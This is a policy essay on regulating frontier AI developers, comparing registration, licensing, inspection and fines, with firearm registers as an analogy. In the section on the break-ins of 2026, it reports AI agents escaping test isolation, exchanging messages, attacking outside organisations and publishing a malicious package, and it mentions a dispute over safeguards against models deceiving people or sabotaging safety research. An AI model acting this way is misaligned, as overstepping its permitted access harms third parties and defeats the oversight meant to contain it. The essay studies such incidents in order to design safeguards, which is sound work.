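Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would give officials early access to models but no power to stop a release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights and supporting software of a covered model at least 21 days before release. The NSA could offer advice, but the developer could ignore it. The bill also sets no rule for what happens if the agency hasn't finished testing after 21 days.

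Warner's bill defines a frontier model by how well it performs, or could perform after modification, on dangerous tasks, so the definition could cover a small model that falls below every compute threshold. The bill would also create another copy of the weights that thieves could target, though the NSA, which would hold that copy, is probably better at guarding secrets than most companies.

The bills by Trahan and Warner would work better together, because Warner's would give officials three weeks to discover a danger and Trahan's would let them act on it. Their penalties differ greatly. Ignoring an emergency order for 90 days could cost a developer $900 million under Trahan's FRONTIER Act, while refusing the NSA access for 90 days would cost $9 million at Warner's minimum rate.

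Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to go to court to block a model, which makes political abuse harder but could take longer than sending a single letter. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal charters borrows from banking, where a firm needs a charter to operate and regulators can revoke it. If her plan followed banking closely, it would come closest to licensing the firm.

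| Proposal | Who could block a model | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | the Department of Energy, by enforcing a ban | the developer did not cooperate with testing |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | the Secretary of Commerce | an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Secure AI Act | nobody | not applicable |
| Anthropic's draft | a federal judge | the government's case in court |
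| Jayapal's charter plan | probably a chartering agency | no bill yet |

For nonproliferation, the best time to block a model is before anyone outside the company has its weights. Only the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make cooperation with testing a condition of every covered release, but it would still allow the release of a dangerous model if the developer had cooperated. The FRONTIER Act could block such a model, but only if officials learned of the danger and acted before its release.

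### Permission before publication

India briefly tried a much broader permission rule. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory didn't set a compute threshold, give a clear test of reliability or explain how to apply. After protests from entrepreneurs, a minister said the rule was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked for warning labels instead.

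India's advisory failed largely because it was vague, which careful drafting can fix. But the free-speech objection applies even to a well-drafted licence. US courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, which lawyers call prior restraint. If the government instead punishes someone after publication, the public can at least read the work and judge whether the government was right to object.

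The closest precedent is the licence that the American government required in the 1990s to export encryption software, including by posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges reached a final decision.

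A developer that wants to publish model weights could make a similar argument. The government could reply that nobody can read billions of numerical weights to learn ideas, as programmers do with source code. It could also compare a model to a drug or an aircraft, which does something in the world however much knowledge went into it. The comparison is strongest for a licence that requires secure data centres, since guarding weights restricts nobody's speech. It is weakest for a ban on publishing weights, the condition nonproliferation most needs because publication cannot be undone.

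The objection would be stronger if officials used a licence to influence what a model says. The Center for American Progress points to the administration's order against "woke AI" and worries that officials could secretly demand political changes as a condition of release. A statute could reduce that danger by limiting the grounds for refusal to specific physical and cyber harms.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must carry the burden of proof, go to court promptly and restrain a film only briefly before a judge decides. Anthropic's draft comes closest to that standard, because officials would have to go to a judge before they could block a model. The FRONTIER Act has short time limits and puts the burden of proof on the Secretary, but the developer would have to start the challenge. Neither Anthropic nor the government made public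 any time limit in the letter of 12 June, which took effect before any judge had seen it.

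## Whether oversight stops known firms from cutting corners

A registered or licensed developer may still skip safety work that it has promised or that the law requires, because careful testing delays releases and secure computers cost money. Officials already know who these companies are, so whether oversight works depends largely on whether a company expects to lose more than it gains by cutting corners.

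### When a penalty outweighs the gain

Economists usually assume that a company breaks a rule when the benefit exceeds the likely punishment, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, apply it to paper mills that exceed their pollution limits. For an AI developer, a penalty deters corner-cutting when

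$$p(F + L) > G.$$

p is the chance that officials catch and punish the developer, and F is the fine. L is the developer's other losses, such as a halted release or departing customers, and G is what it gains by skipping the work.

New York's fine for failing to register, $365,000 over a full year, may be enough to make a company file, because withholding a form with names and addresses saves it almost nothing. A company could gain much more by skipping safety work. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and could gain $50 million by skipping a month of tests and releasing a model early, and that the model would then earn $200 million a month.

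| Sanction | Cost to this developer | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| New York's registration fine, for a year | $365,000 | even certainty is not enough |
| New York's highest fine for a first violation | $1 million | even certainty is not enough |
| New York's highest fine for a later violation | $3 million | even certainty is not enough |
| The EU's highest fine, 3 percent of turnover | $300 million | above 17 percent |
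| A licence withdrawn for three months | $600 million | above 8 percent |

The $50 million figure is an assumption, but New York's fines would be too small even if the true figure were a tenth of that. Prosecutors could claim several violations, which would raise the total. Halting a release can cost a company much more than a fine, and the restrictions of June 2026 showed that the American government can do it. But officials may hesitate to use such a drastic power, and a company that expects them to hesitate will assume a low p.

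New York's Act also does little to increase L. The text on Public.Law gives injured people no right to sue over a violation, and it lets a developer argue that someone else caused the harm. Ordinary lawsuits remain possible, but only the attorney general can seek these fines.

### Why a race increases the gain

G is hard to estimate because it depends on what competitors do. A month's delay does a company little harm if its competitors are delayed too, but a great deal if one of them uses the month to capture the market. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this dependence.

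In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At *e* = 1, a competitor's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds.

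If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to the team. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the cost:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

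with *s* never going above 1. If μ and *e* both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity makes the two-team race completely safe but leaves the five-team race with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race has no regulator, but it is easy to add one that makes both teams choose *s* = 1. Each team still wins half the time, because both subtract the same amount from their capability. A team gets 1 for success and 0 for any other outcome. The rule therefore raises each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5, although neither team would have slowed down alone.

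A team could still gain by cheating in secret. If it reduces its own safety to 0.8 while the other team obeys, its chance of winning rises to 68 percent and its expected payoff rises by 0.04, to about 0.54. A moderate penalty, worth 0.1, would deter this cheating if the chance of detection were about 44 percent. The calculation assumes that the rule binds every team able to win.

The model also gives a reason to keep the technical details in a register confidential, as Hadfield and colleagues proposed for their registry. When both teams in the two-team race know each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team with a close competitor has more reason to hurry. In some versions of the model, however, this information is not harmful.

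A common rule can also be a mistake. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which unsafe developers work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Suppose they are 1.5 times as fast and the risk is *q*. In a short race for a large prize, universal safety is better for the developers as a group when

$$1.5(1 - q) < 1,$$

that is, when *q* is above about 0.33. But unsafe developers keep outcompeting safe ones until *q* reaches 0.78. Regulation helps between those two values, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. Above it developers choose safety for their own sake, and below it a rule slows down progress that would have benefited them all.

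Their measure of welfare averages the developers' own payoffs. If a setback could kill thousands of people who had no part in the race, regulation would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

Han and colleagues also add a simple inspector to their model, who sometimes catches an unsafe developer and takes away its earnings for that round. In one example the inspector catches unsafe developers half the time, yet they still dominate. A round is worth at most 4 units and the final prize is worth 10,000, so a high chance of being caught achieves little when the penalty is so small.

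In a later model from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers can slow down unsafe ones by giving up some of their own speed. A punishment strong enough to stop the unsafe developer works throughout the dilemma zone when the prize is large. Weaker or badly aimed punishment can hold back useful innovation, a problem the paper doesn't find with rewards that speed up safe developers. A licensing agency could offer such a reward by giving faster reviews to companies with good records.

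All these models assume a particular response to incentives by developers. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. Participants played in pairs, and in each round they could choose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but it increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

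Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose the unsafe move about as often as those facing 60 percent. They were more likely to choose it when they had fallen behind. They were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had, with nearly double the odds in one version of the analysis. The researchers had not planned the analysis of opponents and race position in advance, and the boards of AI companies may behave differently from 338 people playing a game. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on larger penalties alone. If companies react mainly to each other, officials may achieve more by acting quickly against the first one that visibly cuts corners.

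### What inspections and fines have changed elsewhere

American safety inspectors choose some workplaces at random, which lets researchers measure the effect of a visit unusually well. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95 percent confidence interval, 2.1 to 17.7 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. There was no detectable loss of employment or sales.

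The word "randomized" in the study's title is slightly too strong. According to a review by the US Department of Labor, the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw but not selected, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The department rates the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as moderate.

The same three researchers then studied a larger programme with a proper control group. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, published by its funder, Arnold Ventures, covers 13,251 of the most hazardous American workplaces, which entered a lottery for inspection between 2001 and 2010. Those selected had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over the inspection year and the following three years, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. If the effect is real, an inspection costing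 about $3,400 prevented 0.8 injuries, which is about $4,250 per injury prevented.

The larger trial deserves more weight, although it counted only injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. It suggests that routine inspections are good value but leave most of the danger in place. Frontier laboratories also differ from factories because nobody yet has a way to recognize a dangerous model as reliably as an inspector can spot a missing guard on a machine.

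The evidence for fines is stronger. Shimshack and Ward studied 217 large American paper mills, which had to report their own water pollution every month, and linked their reports from 1990 to 1996 to earlier enforcement. One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined one, because all of them had learned that the regulator was serious. The effect on the other mills had faded by more than half in the second year.

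The records contain 423 violations but only 24 of these fines, which averaged $48,000. Even if every fine punished a separate violation, the average fine per violation would have been about $2,700. Yet in a typical month, only a little over 2 percent of mills broke their limits. Shimshack and Ward suggest that the mills also feared bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator, which would be part of L. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

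A first fine against an AI developer might therefore matter more than its amount suggests, since the other developers would certainly hear of it. A company's size may also affect how it responds to enforcement. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of air pollution at 116 paper mills, found that mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. The frontier developers that meet New York's size threshold for registration are all big companies.

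The comparison with paper mills has limits. A mill that exceeds its pollution limit for a month saves some money on treatment, while a developer that releases first may win a market. The mills also had to report a measurable quantity, and their employees could go to prison for falsifying it. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present. Regulators have no equally simple measure of a model's safety.

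### Boeing's 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows that a company can mislead its regulator even under one of the strictest licensing systems in the world. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. During development, Boeing made the software considerably more powerful.

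A House of Representatives committee investigating the Boeing 737 MAX reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing therefore had a reason to present the new aircraft as nearly identical to the old one. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. The pilots' manuals did not mention the MCAS flight-control software. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

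Boeing's settlement was worth more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. L was therefore far greater than any saving on pilot training, yet the threat of such losses did not deter Boeing. A large penalty has little effect on people who believe that p is close to zero, and the people making the decisions at Boeing may have thought that a crash was unlikely or that nobody would discover what they had left out.

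Delegation probably lowered p, because Boeing employed some of the people who checked its work. It was also useful, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA. AI regulators would face a worse version of this problem, since developers know far more about their models than officials do. The FRONTIER Act would also have the developer hire its own assessor.

Aviation deaths have fallen sharply during many decades of licensing, so the 737 MAX failure alone is not enough reason to reject it. After the second crash, the FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the United States, but nobody can recall model weights once they are published.

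### Promises and California's first year

Until 2026, most of the safety duties of American AI developers were voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their commitments to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was about half. On protecting model weights, the commitment most relevant to nonproliferation, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

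Those scores depend on what the companies disclosed. A company might guard its weights well but, for good security reasons, not say how. The low scores are therefore only weak evidence that companies broke this promise, though they strongly indicate that the public could not check.

A company can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Armstrong's model helps explain the change, since a team that slows down alone may lose the race without making the winner any safer. The change is also good evidence that a voluntary promise is least reliable when competition is closest.

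ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers, not just Anthropic, have walked back or worked around their safety commitments within two years.

California's SB 53 has made some promises binding since January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and a violation can cost up to $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The company still decides what goes in the framework and may change it.

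The first public accusation came within weeks, after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that it was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place.

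OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It acknowledged that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for whether a model could do this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

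Under SB 53, outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct with its own published rules within days of the release, which increases p. But OpenAI had written those rules and could interpret them in its own favour. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called a violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A regulator with the power to settle what the rules meant before release would have prevented the dispute, whichever side was right.

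California has been preparing to enforce its AI laws. In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). At the time, his office was investigating sexual images made by xAI's chatbot, a very different matter from the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses. By early September, the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had led to no publicly known penalty.

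It is too early to judge the law by its official record because the state's first yearly reports on safety incidents and warnings from employees are not due until 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Shimshack and Ward's results suggest that a fine would have changed behaviour more than an announcement, though a fine without a clear violation would have been unfair.

### The break-ins of 2026

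In 2026, AI agents at two leading developers broke into the computers of outside organisations during tests. In the better-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

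At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Officials already knew both developers, so a register would have prevented neither case. A licence required only for public release would not have covered the tests. Licensing could even have increased the danger, because an agency would demand more tests of hacking ability, and developers often have to switch off a model's safeguards to run them.

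A condition on internal testing is more promising. A regulator could require a developer to prove, before any test of this kind, that the agents cannot reach the internet or one another by an unintended route. To check this, people would try to break out of the test environment themselves. They would probably have found simple configuration mistakes like those Anthropic described, but they might have missed the route that OpenAI's agents found, since OpenAI had not foreseen it.

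| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's test break-ins | GPT-5.3-Codex dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | no help | no help | no help |
| Licence for public release | no help | no help | could have settled the rules first |
| Proof of isolation before tests | might have prevented it | probably would have prevented it | not relevant |
| Routine inspection | unlikely to come in time | could have ended it sooner | might have raised the question |

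The timing of an inspection matters as much as its quality. An inspector who visited OpenAI once a year would almost certainly have missed a three-day attack. Anthropic's problem lasted from April to July, so a quarterly review of network records might have found it earlier. An inspector based permanently at the company would have had a better chance in both cases, but only with access to internal tests.

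Neither company seems to have intended the break-ins, so they differ from a deliberate decision to skip a test. A penalty can still influence how much a company spends on preventing accidents. OpenAI now faces some of the losses that the deterrence inequality includes in L. Fifteen states have demanded answers from the company and accuse it of running the model without adequate safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They also say that OpenAI had "released" the model, though the company was still testing it internally.

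Bonta has also opened an investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites POLITICO. California has unusual leverage because Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. That agreement works somewhat like a licence condition. It existed before the attack and did not prevent it, but it may help the state punish any violation.

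### Whether companies learn to satisfy the paperwork

A common objection to safety regulation is that companies learn to produce the right documents while changing little else. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are especially vulnerable to this because they punish a company for breaking its own framework, so vague promises carry less legal risk than precise ones. After seeing the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a developer's lawyers might well advise it to promise less.

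The workplace and paper mill studies are evidence against the strongest version of the objection. The inspected workplaces in California had fewer injuries, and the mills reduced their pollution after fines. In both cases, however, the government had set the standard, and officials could use numbers to check whether firms met it. An AI framework can pass a review without the model becoming any safer.

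ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* therefore separates compliance assurance, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors could do some of the compliance work, but officials would always judge adequacy, against the government's minimum standards. ARI also wants examiners to both test a company's models and review its practices. Testing may show that a model has become dangerous while the company did nothing, and reviewing the company's practices may show that nobody ran the test.

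American states have been reluctant to require even the compliance check. CSIS reports that New York's bill originally required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Developers in both states need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois will require audits, a stronger rule, but an auditor who checks only compliance could still approve a company that follows a weak framework.

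Judging whether safeguards are adequate is much harder than checking compliance, because experts disagree about which safeguards are sufficient. Officials could set minimum standards that turn out to be wrong, and companies might do no more than meet them. ARI proposes revising the standards regularly and never allowing the margin of safety to fall. Its examiners would resemble the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks. Such teams would be affordable because there are so few frontier developers. Twenty examiners at each of ten companies, at $400,000 per examiner, would cost $80 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of the revenue of the developer in the example above.

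## Who fails to register: evidence from firearms

Examiners can only visit companies that officials know about. A duty to register is meant to identify those companies, but it relies on them to declare themselves. Firearm registers are a hard test of such a duty, because an owner can keep a gun at home for years without any official noticing. The figures below cover how many people declare their guns, not whether gun registers reduce violence.

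### Connecticut and New York after 2013

Both states passed their laws after the December 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook school in Newtown, Connecticut. The laws banned the sale of many semi-automatic guns with military-style features but let existing owners keep theirs if they registered them.

Connecticut's owners had until the end of 2013. Haar (2014), in *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons*, reports that the state police received 47,916 applications by then, and about 2,100 incomplete ones could still follow. He gives two estimates of how many guns the law covered, both based on figures from the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association:

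- The higher one starts from national sales and manufacturing figures, which suggested that Connecticut had 1.2 million rifles in 2011. About 372,000 of them used large magazines, and most of those would fall under the law.
- The lower one starts from 460,000 background checks on people buying rifles from shops between 1998 and 2013. About a quarter of the rifles sold in that period were AR-15s, the best-known type the law covered, which gives 115,000.

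On these figures, owners registered between 13 and 43 percent of the guns. The lower estimate of the number of guns leaves out private sales, and it may be too low because rifle purchases surged in the years when the AR-15 was most popular. Some owners had sold their guns or moved them out of the state, which would make the true shortfall smaller. The NSSF's numbers also deserve some caution because it believed the registration law could never be effective. Even so, the lower estimate implies about 65,000 unregistered guns.

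Mike Lawlor, a senior state official, told Connecticut Public (2014) that the state did not know how many unregistered guns there were and would not go looking for them. He said the goal was fewer guns of the banned type in circulation, which the ban on sales would achieve over time even if the register was incomplete. Another Connecticut Public (2014) report says the state also expected to accept 160 late gun applications, from owners who had signed their forms in time but missed the last mail collection before the deadline.

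*Case Statistics for Firearms-Related Offenses (Dispositions), 2015-2025* (Miller, 2026) lists the outcomes of charges for illegally possessing an assault weapon, with a separate category for first-time violators whose possession had once been legal. Courts disposed of 370 such charges in eleven years, and 52 ended in a guilty verdict or plea. Prosecutors dropped 225 and courts dismissed 92, sometimes because the defendant had pleaded guilty to something else or completed a diversion programme.

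These figures give a rough value for *p*, the chance of punishment in the deterrence inequality. If owners who did not register had two guns each, 65,000 guns would mean about 32,500 such owners. With about 34 charges a year, each owner's chance of being charged in a given year was about one in a thousand. If a charge cost the owner the equivalent of $20,000, the expected cost of not registering was about $20 a year. The number of owners is a guess, and one person can face several charges, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the threat of punishment to be serious.

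Registration in New York was even slower. Owners had until April 2014, and by the following year 23,847 of them had registered 44,485 guns, according to The Trace (2015). The state police published the totals only after a radio host sued for them. The NSSF estimated that the law covered up to one million guns. If it covered one million, owners had registered little more than 4 percent. The NSSF based its estimate on industry sales data and federal background checks, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Yorkers Defy Cuomo's SAFE Act*. The Trace, however, gives the one million as a number of people rather than guns.

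Smith (2016), in *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act*, reports that police had made 11 arrests since the law took effect for failing to register an otherwise legal weapon. The sheriff of Ulster County said his officers were "not actively out looking" for violations, and 52 of New York's 62 counties had passed resolutions against the law. Police did enforce other parts of the law, and PolitiFact counts 11,893 arrests under all of it by February 2017, about four-fifths of them in New York City.

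### Illinois after 2023

Illinois banned the sale of similar guns in January 2023 and gave existing owners until 1 January 2024 to register theirs. About 29,000 owners registered some 69,000 weapons and 43,000 accessories, according to The Illinoize's *69,000 Assault Weapons Registered by December 31*. Another 6,200 owners registered in January 2024, WBEZ (2024) reports.

The 29,000 were about 1.2 percent of the state's 2.4 million licensed gun owners. That percentage is often quoted but is a poor measure of compliance, because most licence holders had no covered gun. WBEZ cites gun advocates and experts who put the number of affected owners in the tens of thousands. It also cites a 2022 national poll in which about 20 percent of gun owners said they had an AR-15-style rifle. If that share held among Illinois licence holders, 480,000 of them would have had something to register, and only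 about 7 percent had done so by the end of January. If there were 60,000 affected owners instead, nearly 60 percent had registered by then.

Some owners had not heard of the duty to register. A critic of the law told NPR Illinois (2024) that many didn't realise it covered certain shotguns and pistols, and that the state could have written to every licence holder. Others planned to make their rifles legal by fitting a part they could remove if a court overturned the ban. A first offence was only a misdemeanour, and many owners doubted that anyone would charge them. The state police kept the register open after the deadline because the law set no penalty for late filing, according to the Lincoln Daily News.

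Leaving a register open can increase registration. The Trace reports that when California first required owners to register military-style guns, they registered only about 7,000 of an estimated 300,000 within the year allowed. By 2015 the state's register contained about 145,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Assault weapon registrations in California are up 43% under new law* (2018) describes a further 68,848 applications in eleven months, after legislators required owners to register more types of rifle.

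### Canada and New Zealand

Canada tried to register ordinary rifles and shotguns as well. It began licensing owners and registering their guns in 1998, according to *Hubris in the North* (2007), a critical study of the system. While the government was trying to abolish the register, Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada reported that by 2006 the register held nearly seven million long guns and the programme had cost more than a billion Canadian dollars.

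Nobody knew how many long guns Canada had. The public safety minister, who wanted to end the register, pointed out in a debate that anyone could raise the compliance rate by assuming a smaller total (openparliament.ca). The register's seven million guns would be 50 percent of the total if there were 14 million, the figure he used as an illustration, and 88 percent if there were eight million. Officials had a similar difficulty with licences. William Baker, a former head of the Canada Firearms Centre, told a committee that his agency used to compare the number of licence holders with a government estimate (openparliament.ca).

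The Auditor General told a committee of the House of Commons of Canada that her 2006 audit had found problems with the accuracy of the register's information. Maclean's' *RCMP report* describes a more favourable police evaluation, which called the register an important tool and put its running costs at $1.1 million to $3.6 million a year. In 2006 the government gave many owners of unregistered long guns an amnesty from prosecution, which it later extended. Parliament ended the long-gun register in 2012.

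New Zealand's register opened in June 2023 with a better starting point, because the country already licensed gun owners. Three years later, 138,115 of 219,955 licence holders (63 percent) had registered, declaring 683,435 guns, according to New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026). The Firearms Safety Authority's *Licensing and Registry Snapshot* (2026) lists 703,894 guns by the end of July.

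The police expect about 1.1 million guns to be registered by the deadline in mid-2028. That is roughly the number of licence holders multiplied by five, the average number of guns per registered owner, so it could be wrong if those who register late own more or fewer. It also leaves out guns that unlicensed people hold illegally. The missing 37 percent can't be counted as refusals because the deadline has not passed, and there is not yet much enforcement to judge. Officials can at least write to every licence holder who has not responded. They also ask licence holders who have no guns to confirm it, so that they can be told apart from those who have not responded.

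| Place | Registered | Estimated number that should register | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | about 50,000 guns, including incomplete applications | 115,000 to 372,000 | 13 to 43 percent |
| New York | 44,485 guns | up to 1 million | 4 percent or more |
| Illinois | about 35,000 owners | tens of thousands to 480,000 | 7 percent to more than half |
| Canada, 2006 | nearly 7 million long guns | no agreed figure | unknown |
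| New Zealand, June 2026 | 138,115 licence holders | 219,955 | 63 percent, two years before the deadline |

The American figures are too uncertain to support a precise compliance rate. They do show that when owners are numerous, the object is easy to hide and officials do not look for it, a large share of owners may fail to register, even if that is a crime.

### When registering amounts to a confession

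Some owners have a legal reason not to register. The US National Firearms Act taxes and registers machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and similar weapons. The original Act did not require people who had followed its rules when making or obtaining such a weapon to register it again, so the duty to register fell mainly on people who had broken those rules. They had to give their name and address, describe the weapon and say where they kept it, and officials could pass this information to prosecutors.

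In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), a man charged with possessing an unregistered weapon argued that the Fifth Amendment protected him because it forbids the government to make people incriminate themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed, because registering would have greatly increased his risk of prosecution and the duty to register was aimed at a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities". Properly claiming this protection was therefore a full defence to a charge of failing to register or of possessing an unregistered weapon.

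The ruling was narrow. The court did not strike down the register, because a few people, such as someone who had found an abandoned gun, could register without admitting a crime. It also said that Congress could still regulate and tax firearms. But it declined the government's request to save the conviction by limiting how officials could use the information.

Congress fixed the problem itself later that year, in Title II of the Gun Control Act. It moved the duty to register to people who would not incriminate themselves by filing. Makers and importers now register each weapon, and anyone who transfers one registers it to the new owner, who cannot register it. Congress also barred prosecutors from using the information in a filing as evidence against the filer for any offence committed before or at the time of filing. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about unregistered hand grenades,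 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new version, holding that the Fifth Amendment does not protect a person against the consequences of crimes not yet committed.

The same argument has come up in Illinois. According to Capitol Fax (2024), the state's lawyers answered a Fifth Amendment challenge by calling registration a "voluntary benefit", because it exempts owners from penalties.

*Haynes* is a small obstacle to a register of AI companies. American courts do not let corporations claim the privilege against self-incrimination, and training a large model is legal, so a developer that files on time admits no crime. A duty to declare stolen model weights would raise the *Haynes* problem for individuals, because anyone who complied would be confessing to having them. Legislators could follow the 1968 amendment and put the duty on the company that lost the weights, which would not incriminate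 itself by reporting the theft.

### Dealers and machine guns

Dealers are much easier to register than owners. Under the National Firearms Act, importers, manufacturers and dealers in the weapons it covers had to register every year and pay a special tax. A dealer has a shop, advertises and buys stock from manufacturers who keep their own records, so an unregistered dealer would have to give up most of their business.

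In 2024, Capitol Fax published an argument that Illinois dealers were obeying the state's ban, based on their complaints about lost sales. The inference is reasonable but indirect, and it comes from a supporter of the ban. The estimates for Connecticut and New York are stronger evidence, since they relied on background checks that dealers had carried out. Lawlor also suggested that the state could compare the checks with the register and write to buyers who had not registered, so records from a few dealers could reveal gaps in registration among many owners.

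The machine gun register works in a similar way. Under the amended Act, the seller must identify the buyer, supply the buyer's photograph and fingerprints, and wait for approval before handing over the weapon. Officials must refuse if the buyer could not lawfully own it, so strictly speaking the buyer needs a licence. Registration happens before the buyer gets the gun, which gives the buyer a strong reason to cooperate. Connecticut instead asked people to register guns they already had.

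Connecticut also has its own offence of failing to register a machine gun. Miller's figures show only 14 such charges in eleven years, compared with the 370 for assault weapons that owners had once held legally. The low number may mean that the machine gun register has fewer gaps, but machine guns are also far rarer, and federal prosecutors handle some cases.

A register of makers and dealers is less effective when people can make the object themselves. In Connecticut, charges for using a machine gun aggressively, or giving one to a child under 16, rose from 7 in fiscal year 2024 to 57 in 2025. The spread of small devices that turn an ordinary pistol into an automatic one may be one cause. Charges for making a gun without a serial number rose from 1 in 2022 to 52 in 2025. More active policing could explain part of both increases.

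### How far AI developers resemble gun owners

The clearest difference is the number of possible registrants. Connecticut had tens of thousands, while the models on Epoch's 2025 list came from only 12 developers. An official could telephone all 12 in a day and would easily notice if one did not answer. A short register is also cheap to run. Canada's programme, by contrast, had cost roughly $140 per registered long gun by 2006, and its staff had to keep millions of entries accurate.

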